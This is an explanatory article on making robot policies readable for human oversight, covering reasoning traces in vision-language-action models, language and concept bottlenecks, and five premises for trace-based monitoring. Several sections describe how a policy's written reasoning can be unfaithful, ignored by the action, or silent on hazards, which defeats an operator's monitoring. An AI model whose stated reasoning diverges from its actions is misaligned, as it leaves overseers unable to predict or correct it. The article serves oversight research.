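# Routing the Internal States of Robots Through Natural Language for Human Oversight

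## What a robot's internal state is and why people want it in words

Routing a robot's internal states through natural language is a design approach in robotics and AI safety meant to let a person read, in ordinary sentences, what the robot is about to do and correct it if the plan is wrong. People can't read most robots that learn their behaviour from data this way, because everything between the camera and the motors is unlabelled numbers. Some engineers train the robot to write out a plan before it moves. Others make it base its decisions on a short list of named quantities, or have a second program describe its computation afterwards. A readout is any human-readable report of this kind, whether or not the robot uses it.

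A robot's policy is the function that turns what it senses into what it does. In current robots the policy is usually a neural network, and its latent state is the set of numbers inside the network that carry information from sensing to action. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, and returned a short string of numbers. The robot's software converted these into a position, an angle and an opening for the gripper, and the cycle repeated with a new image.

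*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) writes a VLA as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid X_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its learned parameters $\theta$, $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, and $X_t$ is the input: the patches of the camera image followed by the words of the instruction, each encoded as a list of numbers. The sign $\sim$ means that the policy gives probabilities for possible actions and draws one of them. The only text in the formula is the instruction, and that comes from the person.

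### From the camera to the joints

A simulated robot arm is at a table with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and some cream cheese on it, and its instruction is "turn on the stove". The task comes from *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. It is one of ten tasks that share the same scene, so the image alone doesn't determine whether the arm should turn a knob or open a drawer. The arm's policy is DeepThinkVLA (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a network of 2.9 billion parameters built to write before it acts. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran it on the stove task and published what it wrote.

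DeepThinkVLA first passes the camera image through an image encoder, which it takes, along with its language model, from *PaliGemma* (2024), an open model for images and text. At its smallest picture size, PaliGemma turns each image into 256 lists of numbers. *TacitVLA* (2026) reports that in a policy with the same type of encoder, each list has 1,152 numbers when it leaves the encoder and 2,048 inside the language model. A single matrix multiplication converts the shorter lists into the longer ones. The words "turn on the stove" also become lists of 2,048 numbers. The image and instruction lists are then joined into one sequence, and each layer of the network recomputes them, mixing information between them.

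In the latent state, the picture alone takes up 256 × 2,048 numbers at each layer, a little over half a million. An engineer can print them all, but none is labeled "knob" or "hot", so researchers have to run experiments to learn what the numbers do. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses attribution, which estimates how much each internal quantity contributed to an output, and activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see what changes. It also cites a study of five VLAs in which summarizing the numbers by averaging them across positions destroyed information needed for the action, even though the averages still allowed a good reconstruction.

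DeepThinkVLA then produces its reasoning trace, the text a policy writes about the scene and its plan. According to the trace for the stove task, the stove is at the right-middle of the table, the knob needs turning, and the arm is close by. The trace ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." A person can read this text, which comes between the instruction and the movement. Because the model writes it before generating actions, Trinh and colleagues could pause at this point and replace the text.

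To produce the movement, the policy then appends 70 empty slots to the sequence, seven for each of ten time steps. Six of the seven hold numbers for moving and rotating the gripper, and the last holds a number for opening or closing it. Every slot draws on the image, the instruction, the trace and the other slots. The network fills all 70 in one pass, choosing one of 2,048 levels between −1 and 1 for each. A short run of movements output at once is called an action chunk. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposed chunking for tasks like inserting a battery, where a policy's small errors compound over time.

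Finally, a conventional controller, like those in the simulation framework *robosuite* (2020), computes the torque for each joint from a desired gripper position and orientation. The arm moves, and after ten steps the policy receives a new image, writes a new trace and outputs a new chunk.

A person could also inspect the seven numbers and learn that the gripper is about to move slightly left and down. But the robot could be reaching for either the knob or a bowl next to it. Watching the arm would eventually show which, though perhaps only once the gripper is already on the wrong object.

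Other policies write text at different rates. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that outputs chunks of 50 actions and writes no trace of its own. A later relative, *π\*0.6* (2025), predicts a line of text naming the current sub-task, but less often than it outputs movements, which run at 50 commands a second. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) writes a plan once per task, then fills in three fields for every chunk: the phase, the state of the gripper and the next action. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model plans the steps and talks to people while a VLA moves the body.

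### Before, beside or after the action

These systems may look alike to an operator, the person responsible for watching, correcting or stopping the machine, because each shows a sentence about a knob and an arm turning one on the operator's screen. How useful the sentence is depends on where it comes in the system's computation.

In DeepThinkVLA it sits before the action, as an input. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had earlier trained a VLA on this pattern, by labelling existing robot recordings with written reasoning and teaching the model to predict the reasoning and then the action. Yin and colleagues express it as

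$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(A \mid V, L, R)\; P(R \mid V, L)$$

with $V$ for the image, $L$ for the instruction, $R$ for the trace and $A$ for the actions. The policy produces a trace from the image and the instruction, then produces actions from all three. Since $R$ stands among the inputs to $A$, changing the trace can change the movement. But $V$ and $L$ stand there too, so the location of the stove can reach the gripper without passing through a sentence. That makes DeepThinkVLA a partial bottleneck; in a strict bottleneck, the readable message would be the action's only input.

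A network can also produce text as a second output alongside the action. The actions then come from $P(A \mid V, L)$, which is not conditioned on the trace. In *TacitVLA*, some training examples use a prompt that requests reasoning and others use a separate prompt for acting directly, so the network learns to do both. When the arm runs on the direct prompt, its movement does not depend on any reasoning the network could have written. If an operator changed "knob" to "drawer" in this kind of side text, the edit would not affect what the arm does.

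The text can also be written after the action to explain it. Such an explanation may be accurate and useful to an accident investigator, but it had no part in producing the movement. Trinh and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the trace in text-reasoning VLAs as "not a log written after the fact but an input".

So information from a robot's internal state has to pass through words only when the text comes before the action. Even then, some of it can bypass the text unless the designer has closed the other routes to the action.

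### The argument for oversight, in five premises

The general argument comes from work on language models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from several leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, called the readable reasoning of such models a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Roboticists argue similarly. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists turning abstract neural states into intermediate steps people can understand as an aim of the field. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that displaying the robot's written thoughts let the team inspect its planned actions and predict its next steps, and describes this as a benefit for trust and safety. The evidence for this benefit is qualitative.

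The claim that readable robots are safer combines several claims that need separate evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. Evidence that a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the output, does not by itself establish that a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading it. Nor does a monitor's success establish that the trace is faithful. By the paper's standard, anyone who makes an oversight claim should separate the steps in their argument that they have tested from those they assume. For the robot at the stove, the conclusion that an operator who reads the trace can catch and correct a dangerous action depends on five premises.

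1. The action depends on the text. Suppose it does not. Trace and movement may still agree, because both derive from the same image, and in a familiar kitchen they might agree for months. But an operator who replaces "turn the knob" with "stop" gets a turned knob. The agreement also has nothing to hold it together in an unfamiliar scene, where the operator needs it most. Better performance does not settle the question: *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves results on the task, from faithful reasoning.

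2. The words mean what the reader takes them to mean. A policy could depend on its trace completely and still use it as a private code, in which "stove" triggers a reach towards the right-hand side of the table, whatever stands there. The operator would then approve one action and get another. How far a policy's use of a word can depart from a person's is visible in the instructions policies receive. Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, reports that the VLA π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove every time for "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". An operator who corrects a trace with a reasonable synonym could fall into the same gap.

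3. The text contains what the reader needs in order to notice danger. Imagine a dishcloth on the burner and a trace that never mentions it. Every word is true, the arm follows every word, and the cloth catches fire. The operator is worse off than with no trace at all if a clean paragraph has reassured them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, score the traces of language models from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and from 0 to 4 on whether an unaided person can understand it, then take the geometric mean, $\sqrt{c \cdot u}$, so that a zero on either makes the whole score zero. For a robot even full coverage may not be enough. If the cloth played no part in the policy's computation, a complete account of that computation leaves it out. Training data can also narrow what a trace mentions. Yin and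 colleagues told the model that annotated their key frames to keep each entry within 50 words and to put no numbers in the sub-task line, which leaves no room there for a speed or a distance in figures. And as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) points out, one step of verbal reasoning typically spans many action chunks, so the sentence can stay the same while the movements under it change.

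4. The cost in performance and speed is acceptable. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* already warned that reasoning through every action can slow a policy significantly. If the price is too high, the other premises may all be true of a robot that nobody deploys, because its makers switched the text off or a competitor sold a faster machine without it. Slowness can also be a hazard in its own right. A plan that took two seconds to write describes the stove as it was two seconds ago, before the pot slid.

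5. An operator can respond in time and to good effect. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a policy predicts its sub-task as text and then outputs 20 actions that take one second to run. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through four words in that second; a 50-word trace takes over twelve. An operator who cannot keep up has a record for the inquiry and no means of prevention, unless the robot waits. Being in time is only half of it, since the correction also has to change the robot's behaviour in the direction the operator intended, the property that makes a trace actionable. "Stop" is a poor correction for an arm that is holding a pan of oil over a lit burner. One way to relieve the operator is to have the robot ask for help, and Parada describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model requests human intervention when it is uncertain. That leaves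 the noticing to the machine, and the operator wanted the words in order to check on the machine.

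## Language bottlenecks: sending the decision through a sentence

A language bottleneck is a design that makes a machine write a message in ordinary words between sensing and acting. The first of the five premises is that the action depends on the message. Whether this holds is determined partly by what other inputs the component that picks the action receives.

The process starts with an observation $o$, which covers the camera image, the person's instruction and anything else the robot senses. One component reads the observation and writes a message $z$. In a strict bottleneck, a second component then chooses the action $a$ from the message alone:

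$$z \sim p(z \mid o), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid z)$$

In a partial bottleneck, the second component gets the observation as well:

$$z \sim p(z \mid o), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid z, o)$$

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a very small strict bottleneck in the form of a two-player signalling game. The instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Both players earn a reward if the button is the correct one for the shape. Once they have learned the game, swapping the message also swaps the button the executor pushes, because the executor has no other information about the shape.

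### How a policy can ignore its own text

Suppose the robot at the stove had a strict bottleneck. It writes "turn the knob on the stove", and the part that moves the arm receives only those words. If an operator replaces them with "open the drawer", that part receives no information about the knob. But the arm can't find the knob from the original sentence, which is the same whether the stove is 40 or 60 centimetres away, and the same sentence always gives the same probabilities over movements. The message would need to include the knob's position and angle, and the robot would need to write a new one whenever something on the table slid.

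Giving the arm the camera image solves this, but it also makes the sentence redundant. Engineers train these policies on recorded demonstrations, in which the trace and the movement both fit the same image and instruction. Information theory has a measure of how much the text adds once the observation is known:

$$I(A; Z \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid Z, O)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the action. If the demonstrator always responds to the instruction "turn on the stove" by turning the knob, in a way the image determines, the two terms are equal and the text adds no information about the action. A network that sets $p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid o)$ for every possible $z$ fits the training data as well as one that uses the text. It also writes sensible traces, which it learned from the same recordings, but editing them has no effect on the arm.

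The measure is above zero when the text settles something the observation leaves open. If two identical mugs are on the table and the instruction is "pick up a mug", a trace that names the left one adds information, and a network that ignores it makes worse predictions. The network may use even redundant text, since the right movement can be easier to work out from "turn the knob" than from half a million numbers from a picture. So a policy with a partial bottleneck can ignore its text but doesn't have to. This happened in a test with two cubes, where *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) found that a frozen Embodied Chain-of-Thought model largely ignored the language command.

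### Latent-language policies

Early work on language bottlenecks used simulated agents and aimed mainly to speed up learning. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) tested the idea on a treasure hunt, among other tasks. In each hunt, the treasure lay at a fixed offset from a landmark on a two-dimensional map, but the agent knew neither the landmark nor the offset.

Andreas and colleagues first trained a policy on 250 hunts for which people had described the treasure's location. The policy scores each possible move $a$ by combining an encoding of the description $w$ with an encoding of the map $x$:

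$$f(a \mid x; w) \propto \text{encode}(w)^{\top}\, W_a\, \text{rep}(x)$$

where $W_a$ is a matrix of learned numbers for that move. A new hunt comes without a description, so a second network generates 100 plausible ones. The agent tries each for about ten episodes and keeps the sentence that earned the most reward. Finally, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward, fine-tunes the policy under that sentence.

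The sentence replaces the list of task-specific numbers a policy would otherwise use, and a person can read it. Andreas and colleagues call this a "linguistic bottleneck". By the formulas above, the bottleneck is only partial, because the policy also uses the map to choose every move and the agent picks only one sentence per task. The final fine-tuning changes how the policy interprets the sentence, and nothing in it rewards keeping the sentence true. Even before fine-tuning, a sentence can help the policy perform a task while describing that task poorly. In an image classification test from the same paper, the model often answered correctly even though its descriptions rarely matched the true ones. Sometimes it only needed to work out that a circle was involved.

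Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, had their agent write new text as it acted. They built a real-time strategy game and recorded 5,392 matches in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. An average match lasted 16 minutes and had 14 instructions, each covering about seven low-level actions. They then trained two networks, an instructor and an executor, to imitate the people in these roles. At each step, the instructor decides whether to issue a new instruction or keep the old one. The strongest version picks from the 500 instructions that people used most often. The executor reads the last five instructions, the map, the condition of each unit and the money available, then chooses an action for every unit.

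This executor couldn't work from the instructions alone. Jacob and colleagues, who later used the same game, put the number of distinct actions available on a single turn at up to $10^{24}$. Picking one of those takes about 80 bits of information, and a choice among 500 sentences supplies about nine, so the rest has to come from the executor's own view of the game. The nine bits still matter. Against an opponent that received no instructions, an executor that read the words in order won 57.9% of matches, while one that treated each sentence as an arbitrary label won 49.6%.

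Jacob and colleagues call this family "latent language policies" and write it as an instructor $I(m \mid o)$ and an executor $E(a \mid m, o)$, which is the partial form. Some later members close one of the routes around the text. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (2021), one model turns a written goal into a series of written instructions for a simulated household, and a second component executes them. In *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (2022), the executor receives the generated instruction in place of the task description. If the observation consists of a scene $s$ and a task $g$, this gives

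$$z \sim p(z \mid s, g), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid z, s)$$

At the stove, where the image alone doesn't settle the task, the choice between knob and drawer would have to come through the sentence, while the position of the knob would still come through the image. In effect, the design forces the goal through the sentence, but only some of the information that guides the movement. This constraint weakens once the arm starts moving, because an image of a gripper hovering over a knob reveals the goal. It also fails in any scene with only one obvious thing to do.

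### Causal Self-Talk: taking away the memory

An agent with a memory can bypass its text in another way. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) studied this in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, using a simulated building with five rooms. The agent starts in the middle room, and four identical ducks stand in the outer rooms. Each duck has a nonsense tag, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by entering the room and looking. The agent gets an instruction like "Collect a gavagai", earns a reward for touching the right duck, and then starts again from the middle with a new instruction. The tags usually stay the same between trials, so remembering them helps the agent.

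The agent's memory $m_t$ is a list of numbers that a network updates at each step from the new observation $x_{t+1}$. A decoder, a small network that Roy and colleagues trained on the true positions of the tags, translates the memory into a message $z_t$ about which tag is in which room. On its own, the decoder only produces side text. An obvious fix is to feed the message back in as an input:

$$m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_t)$$

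When Roy and colleagues tried this and then injected false messages, the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The decoder had produced $z_t$ from $m_t$, so the message contained only information already in the memory, and the network could ignore it without losing anything. The stove example has the same redundancy, except that the message there repeats information from the camera instead of the memory.

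Causal Self-Talk removes the redundancy by wiping the memory during training. At some steps, the memory goes back to its state at the start of the episode, $m_0$, while the current message stays:

$$m'_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_0)$$

The agent now has only the message and what is in front of it. If it doesn't use the message, it has to search the rooms again. In the most successful of three variants, each step of a live episode has a 3% chance of a reset, and the agent then keeps trying to earn reward. The second variant uses recordings to train the reset agent to choose the same actions as the agent with its memory intact. The third trains it to rebuild the lost memory from the message.

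When the message was a set of four room labels, all three variants made the agent go to the room in an injected message much more often than the simple feedback loop did. When the messages were sentences, the effect was weaker, and the memory-rebuilding variant didn't work. Roy and colleagues suggest this may be because each sentence covered one tag, while the labels covered all four.

In these experiments, an injected message takes effect only when the agent's memory is also reset, so anyone correcting the agent must include everything that matters for what comes next. A message can hold all of that in a task with four ducks, but a kitchen robot corrected this way might forget that it had already lit the other burner. Roy and colleagues propose resetting to a more recent memory instead, but had not yet tested this. The policy also still receives the current view directly. The arm at the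 stove sees the knob whatever its message contains, so Causal Self-Talk would make it depend on text only for things it cannot currently see.

### Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, put the text further from the action, in the training process. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy $\pi_i$ and records its episodes $D_i$.
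2. A language model compares the episodes that earned the most reward with those that earned the least, and writes a rule $\mathcal{L}_i$ for getting more.
3. The agent learns a new policy $\pi_{i+1}$ from its experience and the rule.

One of their five tasks is a maze of seven by seven cells, where colours hint at the best route. Red marks cells where the agent should go south, and blue marks cells where it should go north and then east, but only about half of the relevant cells have a colour. The agent keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, its estimates of the future reward from taking action $a$ in cell $s$. Every five episodes, the language model writes a new rule, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH". Prompted with that rule and the current cell, it also supplies a probability $\pi_{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid s)$ for each move. The agent then updates its table as if its next move were

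$$\arg\max_a \big[\, Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the rule. To take made-up values, let $\lambda$ be 0.25, and let the table rate east at 0.6 and south at 0.5 in some red cell. If the rule gives south a probability of 0.9 and east 0.05, south scores about 0.47 and east about −0.15, so south wins. If experience later raises the value of east to 1.5, its score climbs to 0.75 and east wins, whatever the rule recommends.

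This makes the method robust to bad rules, and it also means that the agent doesn't consult the text when it chooses a move. The finished policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each cell, without using the rule. If an operator rewrote the rule while the agent was halfway through the maze, the agent's behavior wouldn't change until the next round of training. Srivastava and colleagues chose this arrangement because the rules are incomplete. A language model that followed the final rules directly, without the table, never solved the maze within the time limit.

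In another task, a game, one agent helped another find coloured balls by sending numbers. The rules steered the pair towards the convention people prefer, in which "2" means ball 2, while agents without rules settled on arbitrary codes. In a robot task, an arm had to lift a heavy paper bag off a shelf. A vision-language model first suggested gripping the handles, where the bag could tear, and the learned rules moved the grip to places like the bottom of the bag. The rules influenced only where the arm gripped. A separate network, trained on 50 recorded movements, planned the arm's path.

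Two image tasks contain a strict bottleneck. A speaker describes a picture, and a listener recreates it from the description without seeing the original. One task uses coloured shapes on a grid, and the other uses photographs of birds, which an image generator recreates. The speaker's prompt includes a rule for what a good description contains. Anything the speaker leaves out is lost, so a description like "a bird on a branch" earns little reward.

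Srivastava and colleagues also gave the text to people. They had 50 university students solve a maze. Some students got a rule learned from a similar maze, some got a picture of the best moves in that similar maze, and some got no help. The students with the rule needed the fewest steps. Twenty crowdworkers rebuilt the shape pictures faster and more accurately from descriptions that followed a rule, and 55% of them preferred those descriptions. Twelve people described birds, and those given a rule wrote descriptions that led to better recreations on two of the three measures.

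These results show that people can learn from what an agent has put into words, which is a different skill from predicting or stopping what it does next. Nobody in the studies had to notice that an agent was about to make a mistake. Srivastava and colleagues warn that rules could create false trust where safety is at stake. One incorrect rule from the number game, "I should choose action 4 whenever the observation is 2, 3, 4, or 5", is worded as clearly and confidently as the correct one.

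### Robots that write before they move

Robot builders have mostly chosen partial bottlenecks, because an arm needs the camera to find anything. Google's *Inner Monologue* (2022) was an early example. A language model kept a running transcript of the person's request, the skills it had selected so far and reports from other programs on whether each skill had succeeded. The model then added the next skill to the transcript, and a separately trained policy carried it out. RT-H (Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) used text to specify single movements rather than whole skills, with "language motions" such as "move arm forward". *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) describes RT-H as querying the same model twice, first for a short-term action in words and then for the movement, with those words as context. Embodied Chain-of-Thought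 combined plans and movements in one longer text.

The same pattern continues in Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and π\*0.6, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from NVIDIA.

| System | What the text contains | How often | What else reaches the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | The next skill, and reports on the last one | Once per skill | Camera image |
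| RT-H | One movement, such as "move arm forward" | Before each action | Camera image and the task |
| Embodied Chain-of-Thought | Plan, sub-task, next movement, positions of the gripper and objects | Before each action; some lines can stay for several steps | Camera image and the task |
| Wulff and colleagues | A short description of the next step | With each action | Camera image, the task and, in some versions, the robot's position |
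| π0.5 | The current sub-task | Less often than movements | Camera image and joint positions |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Steps from a separate reasoning model, and the VLA's own thoughts about its next movements | Once per step for the instructions; thoughts come between actions | Camera image and the robot's state |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | A driving decision and its causes | Once per planned path | Camera images and the car's recent motion |

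Sentences at different levels of abstraction are useful for different corrections. "Turn the knob" gives an operator the goal but could describe many movements, while "move arm forward" specifies the next movement but not its goal. Embodied Chain-of-Thought generates both, so there is more text to read at every step.

The last column matters more for whether the text can be ignored. In Inner Monologue and π0.5, the part that produces the movement doesn't receive the person's original request. Like the latent-language executor without a task description, it must get the goal from the sub-task sentence. RT-H and Embodied Chain-of-Thought pass the request along with the text, so the goal is also available from the request itself. Gemini Robotics 1.5 combines both arrangements. Its reasoning model breaks a long job into written steps and sends them one at a time, so the VLA gets information about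 the overall job only through text. But the VLA also has the step instruction and the image when it writes its own thoughts, so it could in principle ignore the thoughts and still act. The newer Gemini Robotics 2 also has a separate reasoning model.

Word order can make a difference too. Wulff and colleagues trained PaliGemma to push blocks around a table and describe each push, with both parts in a single output. The movement takes the form of special tokens, numbered codes that the model produces in the same way as words. They tried both orders. With the description first, the model follows the partial form, $p(z \mid o)\,p(a \mid z, o)$. With the movement first, it becomes

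$$p(a \mid o)\; p(z \mid a, o)$$

and the description can have no influence on the movement, because the model has already chosen the movement by then. Wulff and colleagues report slightly more accurate movements when the movement comes first, so a designer who cares only about performance may well pick the order that makes the text useless for correction. They also caution that there is no guarantee in either order that the description fits the movement.

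### The Alpamayo driving models

*Alpamayo-R1* is unusually explicit about what a trace should contain. It criticizes earlier driving datasets for being full of vague advice to "be cautious" and irrelevant remarks about sunny weather. Its own traces must name a decision from a fixed list and link it to its causes. The list has seven decisions about speed, such as yielding to a pedestrian or following the car ahead, and eight about steering, such as changing lanes or shifting within the lane to avoid an obstacle. A trace contains at most one decision of each kind. The causes are open-ended and can include traffic lights, other road users or roadworks.

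People and a language model, GPT-5, wrote the training traces by watching recorded drives. To identify causes, the annotators could use only the two seconds before the driver reacted, so that they couldn't cite something that hadn't happened yet. They used the next six seconds to determine what the driver did. The traces therefore give plausible reasons reconstructed from the recordings, and the model learned to produce reasons of that kind. The instructions also told annotators to include only what influenced the decision, so a trace would omit a cyclist the driver overlooked, even though an operator would most want to know about that cyclist.

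The car's path comes from a second network, the action expert. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, ten for each second of driving. At every step it calculates a correction

$$\mathbf{v}_\Theta(a_t,\, o,\, \text{Reason})$$

from the unfinished path $a_t$, the observation and the trace. The observation is right there in the formula, so this is a partial bottleneck.

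The bottleneck is even looser than the formula suggests, because the action expert never receives the trace as plain text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that each layer of the action expert reads the full cache of the matching layer in the language model. This cache holds lists of numbers for every position in the sequence, including both image patches and words. Beyond the first layer, the numbers stored at the word "pedestrian" depend on the word and on everything before it, including the images. Even if an engineer hid all the image positions from the action expert, visual information could still reach it through the word positions. A strict bottleneck would require passing the words as text to a network that has not seen the images, as in the picture-description tasks above. The same applies to any VLA in which one network writes the trace and then goes on to produce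 the action.

Later versions keep the same core and add more text around it. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5 has an 8.2-billion-parameter language model and a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert, and outputs a 6.4-second path alongside its trace. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* adds that it accepts written driving commands like "turn left in 200m" and answers questions. Such commands let a person influence the plan through the input, which is different from correcting what the model has written.

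Alpamayo 2 Super, released in 2026, is a much larger model, with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA describes its action expert as converting the model's "internal representation" into a path. The model can also state its plan as a "meta-action", a short label such as "yield" or "stop", and NVIDIA suggests using the label to check whether the path agrees with the stated intent. In NVIDIA's sample code, one command returns a path with a trace, and a separate command returns a trace with a meta-action. The label therefore comes from a different run of the model and has no part in producing the path, even when the two agree, though a disagreement is a useful warning. NVIDIA also presents the model as a teacher for smaller models that would run inside the car, and a developer training one of these could leave the traces out.

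### General-purpose models that write commands and code

A language model without any training in robot movement can also operate a robot by writing instructions for software that already controls the motors. In the simplest version, the model issues one command at a time, such as "walk forward", and looks at a new image after each. A person can read every command, but the model's reasons for choosing it remain in its latent state, except for any it writes down, so this is another partial bottleneck with short messages.

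Writing a program gives a person more to inspect. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to an off-the-shelf robot dog. The model had to connect to the dog's camera and laser scanner, write software to steer the dog and track its path, detect a beach ball and fetch it. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code. A researcher typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task.

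A program like this still uses live sensor data, so it is the message $z$ in $p(a \mid z, o)$, but it also specifies how the observation $o$ affects the action $a$. If a line makes the dog turn left whenever the ball is left of centre, an operator can read that line, predict what the dog will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet, and change the behaviour by editing the line. A VLA's trace contains the plan for one moment, and the network still determines how camera input affects the motors.

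Claude's code makes only part of the robot's control readable. Object detectors are usually neural networks, so a person can see that the program has found a ball at some position, but not how. Ilie and colleagues note that none of their tasks involved low-level control of the dog's movements, so the step from "walk forward" to the motion of each leg was also outside Claude's code. The code also doesn't show why the model wrote it. For example, Opus 4.7 chose an outdated algorithm for detecting the ball. A reviewer who knew the field could spot this in the program, but others would have approved it.

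Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed the year before, but it didn't fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but it failed to correct for where the ball rolled. People with a hand controller had managed this after some practice, by watching each nudge and adjusting the next one. The volunteers had also failed when they tried to write a program for the same job, and only a researcher with more robotics experience had succeeded.

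## Concept bottlenecks: sending the decision through named quantities

When a free-text trace doesn't mention a hand near the burner, the reader can't tell whether there is no hand or the policy missed it. A concept bottleneck replaces the text with a fixed list of named quantities, such as "hand near the burner: 0.10", and the network must fill in every entry each time. If the output depends only on the list, the design is a strict bottleneck.

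*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turned this older idea into a general method for neural networks. The method resizes one layer to have one number per concept, then trains each number to match a label from a person. The first part of the network, $g$, turns an input $x$ into concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, $f$, computes the output $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$ from those values alone. The paper's tasks included grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

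Their joint method trains both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ runs over the training examples, $L_Y$ measures the error in the final answer, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the concept labels have little effect on training, and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Sequential training first fits $g$ to the concept labels, then trains $f$ on $g$'s predictions, including its mistakes. Independent training trains $f$ on the true concept labels instead, so $f$ doesn't receive $g$'s predictions until the system is in use.

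On the X-rays, the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. The X-ray task suits the method unusually well because radiologists already use those concepts to assign the grade, while nobody has a comparable list of concepts for cooking.

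### Overwriting a wrong concept

The attraction for oversight is test-time intervention, in which a person replaces a wrong concept value and the network recomputes its output. Suppose the arm at the stove has reached the knob, and a last stage decides whether to turn it. The stage receives three concepts between 0 and 1: gripper on the knob ($k$), pan on the burner ($p$) and hand near the burner ($h$). With weights invented for the example, the probability of turning is

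$$P(\text{turn}) = \sigma(3k + p - 6h - 1), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Steam hides most of the hand from the camera, and the network outputs $k = 0.95$, $p = 0.8$ and $h = 0.10$. The score is 2.05, which gives an 89% chance of turning the knob. An operator who can see the hand changes $h$ from 0.10 to 1, which lowers the score to −3.35 and the chance to 3%. The operator needs to know only whether a hand is there and doesn't need to understand joints or torques.

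Koh and colleagues tested corrections with a program that looked up the true labels, instead of a person. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when the program corrected all ten, since $f$ had learned from true values, but slightly worse results when it corrected none. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ became slightly less accurate when it received the true values. Its concept numbers had moved away from their labels, and $f$ had adapted to those numbers. Koh and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy could respond quite differently to corrections, so a designer has to test the override itself.

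The order of corrections matters too. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that halving the error on the birds took 43 corrections per picture in random order, but only 12 when the least certain concepts came first. At the stove, that rule would have the operator check the pan first, because its 0.8 is closest to 0.5. Correcting it to 1 moves the chance of turning only from 89% to 90%, and the hand is still unchecked. Another of their rules ranks concepts by how much correcting each one is expected to change the output, and with these numbers it puts the hand first.

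### Concept policies for teams of robots

A robot that learns by trial and error has no correct answer $y$ to copy. Its concept policy therefore combines the concept error with a reinforcement-learning loss:

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

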